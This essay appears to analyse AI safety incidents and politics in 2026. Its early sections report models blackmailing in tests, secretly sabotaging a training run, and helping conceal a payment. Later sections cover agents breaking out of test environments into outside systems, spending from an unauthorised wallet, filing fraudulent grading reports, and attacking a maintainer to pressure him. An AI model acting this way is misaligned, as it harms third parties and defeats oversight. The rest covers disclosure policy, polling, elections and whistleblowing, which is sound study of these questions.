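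Another of its replies is weaker. In 500 further runs, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was a test. Anthropic suggested that its tests might therefore underestimate the danger, but acknowledged that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. The experiment showed that safety training did not reliably prevent blackmail when blackmail looked like the only option, but it did not show how often a real agent would be in that position.

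All 16 models are now old, and Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. They looked for new failures in newer models and found several. In one simulation, an AI company planned a training run that its research agent had objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the run in 11 of 20 trials, and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, intervened secretly once. Ten other models never intervened secretly in 200 trials, although many of them blocked or altered the run and told the team. In another simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors.

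These scenarios also came from a deliberate search for failures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 trials that it might be in a test. It has nevertheless become harder to claim that nothing similar happens outside a laboratory. In 2025 Anthropic knew of no such case in real use, but Lynch and colleagues could later cite one. After a volunteer who maintained a popular piece of software rejected an AI agent's contribution, the agent published an article attacking him personally to make him reverse the decision.

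### The incidents of 2026

The main incidents differed widely in how long it took for the affected organisation, and then the public, to find out.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer identified it | When the affected organisation knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models enter Hugging Face | From about 10 July | 19–20 July | By 16 July, through its own detection | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
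| Three intrusions by Anthropic models | From April | 24 July | 27 July, for the two that Anthropic could reach | 30 July |
| OpenAI agent enters the Australian Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | OpenAI emailed on 10 September | 24 September, Australian time |
| A fourth intrusion by an Anthropic model | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |

**Hugging Face.** OpenAI's models reached dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and several credentials. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, but OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. Details became public slowly. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described its role and promised a technical report. Three days later, executives at other AI companies were pressing it for more details (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*).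 Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted the details released for others to study and asked for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence (IT Pro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). By 29 July, Hugging Face had published an in-depth report, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

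OpenAI published its full account on 26 August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. It disclosed the warning signs from late May, which the July announcement had not mentioned. It also disclosed that the agents had caused an outage in early July, and that OpenAI had repaired the affected system and resumed testing days before the agents reached Hugging Face. In response to the breach, OpenAI had locked away the model chiefly responsible and paused reinforcement learning, a major stage of training, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

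Few people doubted that the breach had happened. Hugging Face had detected it before OpenAI admitted anything, and the two companies agreed on the main facts even though they had different reasons to slant their accounts. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, also investigated the models' behaviour and published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's report.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It found that three models had broken into three organisations. In the most serious case, a model obtained several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then used what it collected to get into a security company's infrastructure.

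Anthropic published within a week of finding these cases, but its explanation turned out to be wrong. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. The prompts had said there was no internet access, a misconfiguration had left access open, and the models appeared to believe that the real companies were part of a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation on 9 September, after rerunning the model in the Mythos 5 case from points in the original record, with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It also accepted that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. The same caution applies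 to the 2025 runs in which Claude Opus 4 wrote that the blackmail scenario was real.

The September report added the fourth incident, which the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. It also tested newer models in a replica of the Mythos 5 scenario, where they took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. A company that publishes quickly will sometimes get the cause wrong, and requiring a second report is a better way to deal with this than delaying the first.

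An AI agent researching medical spending entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal. Prime Minister Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations, and officials were examining whether agents had compromised three other government systems, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026).

Emails later tabled in the Australian parliament show where the delay that Albanese complained about arose, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates. For up to 54 days after the breach, OpenAI had no internal record of it. For at least another 29 days, OpenAI had documented the breach but had not told Australia. The Australian government accounted for the last 14 days, and its staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay,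 but a government can also have reasons to control when bad news comes out.

**OpenAI's list.** OpenAI's new reporting framework came with six cases. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported them alongside a new internal process for raising safety issues. On 6 October, Sam Altman said that more disclosures were coming but that none would be as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). By 16 October, the list had grown to 19 cases.

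Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. It rated two of the four newest "critical", including the one involving hospital bed data. In another, on 26 June, a model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use, and OpenAI found out in September. In the latest, on 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports on its own findings. OpenAI says it has since blocked models from the live internet during training and testing. The list gives the public much more information than it had before, but OpenAI decides which incidents to include and how to rate their severity.

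### Danger as advertising

A sceptic can object that labs publicise danger as marketing, since a model that breaks out of its test environment must be very capable. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July gives this some support, because it credited the models with "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models. Alarm can also help a company's lobbying. On 9 September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) used the advance in AI capabilities to argue for the kind of national safety law that OpenAI favours.

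These disclosures do not look like the work of companies that were mainly advertising, which would publish promptly and choose their most flattering cases. OpenAI kept quiet about the German wiki incident until outsiders exposed it, and about the Medicare incident for at least a month. Anthropic's models got in through a misconfigured test environment using basic techniques, which was not a flattering case. Both companies also stopped valuable work. In the blackmail tests, Anthropic's model tied for the worst score.

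A company can have a commercial motive and still be telling the truth, so independent confirmation is a better test of a result than motive. Hugging Face could confirm the July breach from its own systems. Anyone could rerun the blackmail tests, because Anthropic published the code. The objection about motive is strongest when a developer announces that an unreleased model is dangerously capable and lets no outsider test it.

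Dramatic stories can also hide the careless security that critics see behind many of these incidents. An expert quoted by Scimex (2026), a science news service, warned against using "The AI went rogue" to shift responsibility away from the institutions behind the systems. For example, OpenAI found that it already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models but had not switched this monitoring on for the tests that led to the breach. It estimated that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face.

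### The incentive to stay silent

If disclosure brings hearings, lawsuits and hostile headlines, companies may disclose less. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the case was likely to raise questions about liability. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible.

Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a company $50 million in lost business and delayed releases. If the company hides it and an outsider exposes it, the company loses the same $50 million plus another $50 million for the cover-up. Silence is then cheaper on average unless the chance of exposure is above 50%. A regulator could change this in two ways:

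- **Punish concealment more.** If the cover-up costs an extra $450 million, exposure costs $500 million in all, and disclosure is cheaper once the chance of exposure passes 10%.
- **Protect prompt reports.** If a company that reports quickly loses only $10 million, because the regulator waives fines and keeps trade secrets confidential, the threshold is also 10%, even if the penalty for concealment stays at $50 million.

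The events of 2026 suggest that concealing incidents was already harming AI companies' reputations. Australia complained about late disclosure, and the wiki episode embarrassed OpenAI partly because the company had said nothing. The day after the researchers published, OpenAI promised a reporting framework. It also wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted Anthropic to search its own records in July, and harsh punishment could discourage such disclosures.

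Protecting companies that report promptly could let careless ones escape the consequences of their carelessness. A sensible rule would protect the act of reporting but still let victims claim compensation. It would also exclude companies that had ignored earlier warnings, because otherwise companies would have little reason to act on problems their own staff noticed.

Neither change gives a company a reason to look for incidents. A company that keeps poor records can truthfully say it knew of none, while one that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts gives its critics material to use against it. Compulsory reporting therefore has to include a duty to keep and search records. It would also apply to competitors, so a company would not look more dangerous than the others just because it disclosed more.

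The authorities also have to be ready to receive the reports. OpenAI emailed its warning about Medicare to an address where Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, takes security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff took until 15 September to confirm the weakness, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

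## Public opinion, campaigns and elections

After people outside a company learn what its models did, politicians face pressure only if some of those people care enough to apply it. Most news doesn't produce that pressure. Political scientists have long studied why some disasters lead to laws while others drop out of the news, and three of their theories yield usable predictions about AI incidents.

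### Why a bill has to be ready before the alarm

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) is about focusing events, which are sudden and fairly rare, cause harm or suggest that worse harm could follow, and affect a particular place or community. Because policymakers and the public learn of these events at about the same time, groups that normally can't get a problem discussed can use them before officials and industry have decided how to explain what happened.

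The break-in at Hugging Face only partly fits this description. It was sudden and rare, and it suggested that worse could follow, but it injured nobody, and the public learned of OpenAI's role only later. On Birkland's account, such an incident should change the political agenda only if somebody mobilises around it. That is roughly what happened, since policymakers in Washington reacted much more to Jacob Coxon's resignation than to the attack itself.

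John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that recognition of a problem, specialists' proposals and politics (the public mood and who holds office) develop largely independently. When all three come together, a "policy window" opens, usually for a short time. An alarming result can make people recognise a problem overnight, but it does little to speed up drafting. Specialists still have to write the text, meet objections and win over colleagues, so a proposal has to exist before the alarming result to be ready while the window is open.

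Suppose that attention to an incident halves every three weeks, and that legislative leaders will make time for a bill while attention is at least a quarter of its peak. That gives a bill six weeks to pass. A bill that is already drafted and needs four weeks to pass would make it in time. A bill that also needs ten weeks of drafting would not be ready to pass until week 14, when attention has fallen to about 4% of its peak.

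Congress had even less time to act in September 2026. Coxon's post appeared on 8 September. Three days later, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, but that federal lawmakers were still at the "concepts of a plan" stage. The House of Representatives would meet on only four more days before the November election, too few to draft, debate and pass a new law on frontier AI.

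Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, already had a bill that would require a "kill switch" in AI systems. But House Republican leaders, who controlled the calendar, showed no sign of urgency, and the Speaker scheduled a narrow bill on data centres instead. In Kingdon's terms, AI safety had a problem and at least one proposal but lacked favourable politics. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht had advised people working on AI policy to prepare for the period right after the midterms and to pass something before the next primaries closed the policy window again.

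Kingdon also observed that a policy window can close because people feel they have dealt with the problem. A voluntary agreement can have that effect even if it binds nobody, so campaigners for a law have reason to worry when a government announces such an agreement at the height of public concern.

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that public attention to some problems follows an "issue-attention cycle". A problem goes largely unnoticed for some time, until the public discovers it with alarm and feels confident of solving it. People then realise what they would have to give up to solve it, gradually lose interest, and afterwards return to it only briefly. Downs expected this cycle for problems that do not directly hurt most people and that arise from arrangements benefiting many. AI incidents fit this description well. Few Americans noticed any effect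 of the Hugging Face attack on their own lives, and many like AI products. In an October 2025 Yahoo News/YouGov poll, cited in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

But Downs noted that institutions created during the alarm usually outlast it. If that holds for AI, campaigners should use a moment of high attention to get something that will keep working after attention fades, such as an inspectorate with its own budget, rather than a promise that companies keep only while journalists are watching.

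### What people believe and what they vote on

Most Americans were worried about AI before the summer of 2026. In the Yahoo News poll of 1,770 adults, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that people would lose control of AI as it advanced. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*, written before the July incidents, reports that 26% of voters had positive feelings about AI and 46% had negative ones.

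Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), published on 16 September 2026, eight days after Coxon's post, probably overstates the change in public opinion by suggesting a rise of ten points in under a year. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), published the same day, reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 15% might well call that a moderate risk, but would not call extinction likely. People whose opinions had not changed could therefore answer differently depending on whether a poll asked if there was a moderate risk of extinction or if extinction was likely.

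A question repeated over time is better evidence. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The two readings are three years apart, so they can't show how much of the rise among liberals came from the events of that summer.

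In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of respondents were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. A Quinnipiac computer scientist said Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that people wanted AI development slowed but not stopped.

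These polls measure agreement, which is easy to give. Politicians also need to know how many people would change their vote. The closest evidence is about data centres, the large buildings of computers that run AI. In an NBC News poll from October, cited in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), only 3% of respondents called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country.

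If 86% of the 300,000 voters in a district support safety standards, that is 258,000 people. But if only 3% of all the voters rank the issue first, and a third of those would switch parties over it, 3,000 votes move. That changes the margin between the candidates by 6,000 votes, or two percentage points, which threatens a representative who won by one point but not one who won by ten.

### Whether warnings change minds

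An experiment can isolate the effect of information on opinion by showing different information to randomly chosen groups, whereas polls taken before and after an event also reflect whatever else happened in between. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society, or stressed its benefits.

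The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more throughout. Campaigning about extinction therefore does not seem to distract people from bias or jobs, as critics had feared it would. But the online survey recorded only immediate reactions to headlines, so it does not show what people would think a month later.

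Research on other subjects gives some idea of how large and lasting changes in opinion can be. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) reports an experiment in which people read one of five opinion articles. Readers moved about half a point towards the author's view on a seven-point scale, and the change lasted at least a month. Democrats and Republicans moved by similar amounts. None of the articles was about AI, and each argued for a policy at some length, unlike a headline about a rogue agent. The study also didn't measure whether readers would vote on the policy, and public pressure over AI is weakest in how people vote.

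### How campaign groups apply pressure

Campaign groups try to turn agreement into votes. They can make an issue matter more to voters, or they can make it risky to ignore a small number of committed people.

Protests work best when they reach somebody who can grant the demand. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) includes a photograph of people protesting against an AI data centre outside the municipal building in Kenilworth, New Jersey, in October 2026. Local governments in the United States generally control what anyone may build, so those protesters had gone to the right place. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind stopped developing AI after hunger strikes outside their offices in September 2025. The hunger strikers were asking for far more, and either company would have given its rivals an advantage by agreeing.

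Open letters have a similarly poor record with companies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no leading lab paused. Letters do better at showing politicians that a position has respectable or unexpected supporters. Steve Bannon, formerly President Trump's chief strategist, signed the institute's October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. By September 2026, *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) was describing Bannon and Sanders, a left-wing senator, as allies in the backlash.

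Scorecards summarize a politician's record for voters. Newsweek rated every member of Congress from 1 ("AI Skeptic") to 5 ("AI Booster") based on votes and public statements. Opponents can use such a record in advertisements. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews won her race after calling Senator Darline Graham "Data Center Darline."

Much of the campaign money in AI politics goes through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with the candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two main networks. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) adds a third camp, the "AI populists", who object mainly to the power of the companies that control AI.

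| Network | Main backers | Aim | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman | Light regulation, and one national law that overrides state laws | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First | Anthropic, which gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm | Binding rules for frontier developers, with support from both parties | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
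| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Make money from the AI industry a liability for candidates | All 11 of their targets lost |

Andreessen and Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, together more than Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit arm. OpenAI's president and Anthropic were on opposite sides. A developer that funds a campaign for stricter rules may believe in them, but it also gains influence over what they contain.

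### The November 2026 midterms

Gage, citing Transformer's campaign finance tracker, reports that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November. Industry-backed groups spent $27.9 million of this, while safety and populist groups, which wanted more regulation, spent $44.4 million, about 60% more. Stan, using another tracker, gives a total of $79 million across 68 seats.

The most expensive fight over AI was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future, an industry group, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

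In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, which can give a group an impressive success rate. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives an example from the cryptocurrency industry's main network, which advertised wins in 86 of 93 races. The network won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive races. Leading the Future's three competitive defeats are therefore more informative than its safe wins. The most expensive was Graham's, on which it had spent $4.8 million.

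The populists' perfect record should also be interpreted cautiously. Both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 defeats in their combined record involved ten candidates, nine of them Republicans running in a terrible year for their party. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, counts 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats for the Democrats. Gage warns that the effect of the groups' spending is hard to separate from that of the national swing to the Democrats.

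Public First's results help separate the effect of AI safety from the effect of party, because the network backed candidates in both parties for the same cause. Its Democrats won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, but most of its Republicans lost. Party mattered far more than AI safety, since the Republicans should have done better if voters had been choosing mainly on that issue.

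Analysts have drawn different conclusions about AI's role in the election. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote for Transformer the morning after the election that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. WilmerHale judged that AI "stood out as a newly prominent issue". These views are compatible, since an issue can be prominent in a campaign without changing many votes. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democratic victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

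Supporters of that stronger view can point to the NBC exit poll, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The figure in NBC's October poll was only 3%, but that poll asked for the single most important issue, while voters can name any number of major factors. Voters also sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, where they could judge the issue on its own.

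Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were AI boosters. This means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats. If 85% of all Republicans in close races were boosters, about 13 of every 15 losers would be boosters even if supporting AI had no effect on the results.

The best evidence that AI was not decisive is in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Most Republican voters opposed having a data centre built near them, but most of those opposed still voted Republican. Reason adds that Democrats who led their advertising with data centres tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, although it suggests that they had little to gain from the issue because candidates of both parties had turned against data centres. On balance, Hashim seems right about votes for Congress.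 AI may still have had some indirect influence. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) argue in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that it touched on concerns that did decide votes, such as the economy, corruption and government for the wealthy.

Whether voters' anger leads to safety standards also depends on what they were angry about. WilmerHale lists job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots as the AI issues on which candidates campaigned, but not models that break out of tests. Pressure over electricity bills can produce a moratorium on data centres, which would slow AI development somewhat but is not a safety standard, because it would not oblige any developer to test a model. The Speaker's choice of a data centre bill in September suggests that legislators can easily answer the more popular complaint.

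Even so, the election could change AI law even if AI decided no seats. White points out that much of the crypto groups' influence came from lawmakers' fear of them, and the influence of AI money depends on the same fear. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported in late October that AI super PACs were already changing tactics because of a bipartisan backlash. That month Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's groups less, and thinks a bill requiring testing of the most powerful models could become law in early 2027 if President Trump signs it.

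WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas about how companies test their models. It advises clients to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators. Companies that follow this advice may promise less but will have more reason to follow through.

### How the pressure fades or splits

People can get used to alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes in the United States killed more people where a larger share of past warnings had been false, apparently because residents had learned to ignore the sirens. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29%.

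Listeners may dismiss a warning about the next ten years if nothing visible happens, even though it is too early to call the warning false. One senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that people who made extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. Regular disclosure may add to the problem, because each new entry on a list like OpenAI's is a little less newsworthy than the one before, though still useful to a regulator. The polls do not show that the public as a whole has grown numb, since liberals became more worried during three years of repeated warnings. Habituation is more likely to affect how long people pay attention than what they believe, which is another reason not to make a safety rule depend on news coverage.

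Partisan division is easier to see. The three-point gap between conservatives and liberals in 2023 had reversed by September 2026 and grown to 17 points. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. If concern about AI becomes associated with Democrats, a Republican legislator gains little by voicing it. With 55 seats, Senate Democrats would need five Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require.

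Politicians are less divided than these figures suggest. Newsweek found the two parties' average positions close on AI safety and far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 on its five-point scale and Democrats 1.97. Many Republican voters must also favour standards. If Republicans made up 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents, and all of the 14% who did not support independent standards were Republicans, just over half of Republicans would still have supported such standards. A bill about testing models could therefore attract Republican votes that a bill about data centres would lose, so combining the two would be a mistake.

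The winning party may also split. Irwin, Hashim and Ford expect Democrats to fracture over AI, because very different candidates won without agreeing on a policy. Some want to make developers safer, others want to break the industry's power, and others mainly want lower electricity bills. Representative Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that the party can't wait until the 2028 presidential election to deliver. Leicht's timetable is shorter, since the primaries come before the election.

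## Pressure from researchers and employees

An AI developer's own researchers can put pressure on it faster than voters can. They can take a demand directly to the chief executive and leave for a rival if it is refused, while voters depend on politicians who must first win an election and then pass a law.

### Why developers depend on their staff

Few people know how to train the most capable models, and several very rich companies compete to hire them. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. The episode shows how little a board can do when nearly all its staff make the same threat and another company is ready to hire them, although these employees were not asking for a safety standard.

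Employees also know things that outsiders can only guess, such as how unreleased models behave, which warnings reached managers and how the managers responded. A company will find it harder to claim that an employee doesn't understand its work than to claim this of an outside critic. Employees have less authority on questions beyond their work. Someone who trains models, for example, can describe the pressure to train the next one but has no special knowledge of how likely human extinction is.

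Mowshowitz, a blogger who favours stronger AI safety measures, warned lab employees in his commentary *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they would probably lose influence over time. As AI systems do more of the research, a company loses less when a researcher resigns.

### Leaving, speaking out and reporting

An employee who thinks the company is behaving dangerously can resign, speak publicly or report it to an authority.

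When a researcher resigns, the company loses their skills, but it also loses someone who was arguing for caution. Resigning can also be expensive for the researcher, because labs pay partly in shares or stock options that vest (become the employee's to keep) over several years. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation set off September's alarm, told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before his options vested (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*). Unvested equity therefore discourages people from leaving, but giving it up makes those who leave more believable.

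Confidentiality terms cover technical secrets, which often include detailed evidence that a model is dangerous, so insiders who speak publicly tend to give opinions without the evidence behind them. Non-disparagement terms forbid criticism altogether. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements had contained a non-disparagement term with no end date, and that people who refused to sign risked losing equity that had already vested. OpenAI then dropped the threat and released most former employees from the term. Even without such a term, an employee who owns shares loses money if a public warning lowers the share price.

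An employee who reports to an authority can usually include confidential details, because the law often overrides contracts that forbid sharing them. The main danger is retaliation, because an employee who loses their job also loses their unvested equity. Reporting may also achieve nothing if the authority has no power over the problem, and the public may never hear about the report.

### What the law protects

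California's SB 53 protects some of the people who report. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee, or use a contract to silence one, for informing the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, meaning roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
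- The company has broken the law's rules for frontier developers.

If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and inform their officers and directors at least every quarter.

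However, the law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It probably would not have protected Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a model, and who addressed the public rather than an authority. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government, but Coxon complained about a reckless race, which is not in itself illegal. The law therefore gives the most protection to employees who report to authorities, which creates the least public pressure.

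A federal law could protect employees in every state if its terms were clear. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework whose whistleblower provisions depend on the phrase "severe risk" without defining it. Employees would have to decide whether to risk their jobs without knowing if the law covered them.

### The July statement

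On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of competing labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

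Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported the number of signatures at launch. The statement's website soon listed 1,171, and the total passed 1,300 by September. The signatories included:

- **Anthropic:** Dario Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann
- **OpenAI:** Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer
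- **Google:** Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment
- **Meta:** Shengjia Zhao, its chief AI scientist

Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Mowshowitz reproduces a count that put the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The staff totals came from LinkedIn, so the percentages are approximate. Mowshowitz noted the conspicuous absence of Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI.

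The signatories did not ask anyone to pause or slow down now. They did not specify what the tools should be, set a threshold for using them or threaten to leave. The signatories included Dean Ball, the policy researcher who proposed optional private regulators and now works at OpenAI. He said he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for it.

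Mowshowitz thought this modesty was wise, because people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or when to act. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, called the statement too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed in the same way about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately. He wanted the signatories to ask for an option to stop. Mowshowitz preferred Soares's wording but thought it would have lost them many signatures.

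Both are probably right, but such statements are limited because a request that a chief executive can comfortably sign doesn't require much of them. One reader of Mowshowitz's commentary observed that employee letters work when they put pressure on management, as in 2023, whereas this one tried to change the policy of a government that dislikes ceding decisions to international bodies. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied in effect that such letters are useful because they make it easier for officials to justify acting.

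### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced his resignation in seven posts on X on 8 September, after three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, adding that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. He said Anthropic's staff understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

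Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. Coxon also objected to private companies making such a decision alone, and said he was leaving the industry.

Two days later, an Associated Press story in Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), reported that 100 million people had seen the posts. By 13 September they had 169 million views, according to paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). That was 28 times as many as when Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024. View counts include repeat views, but the difference is still large.

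The response of Coxon's colleagues helps explain it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making models behave as intended) at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

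Several researchers had left AI labs with similar warnings before, as Nolan notes, but staff still at the labs had not confirmed those warnings so openly. A company can't easily suggest that a former employee is bitter or badly informed when its own head of alignment science agrees with him.

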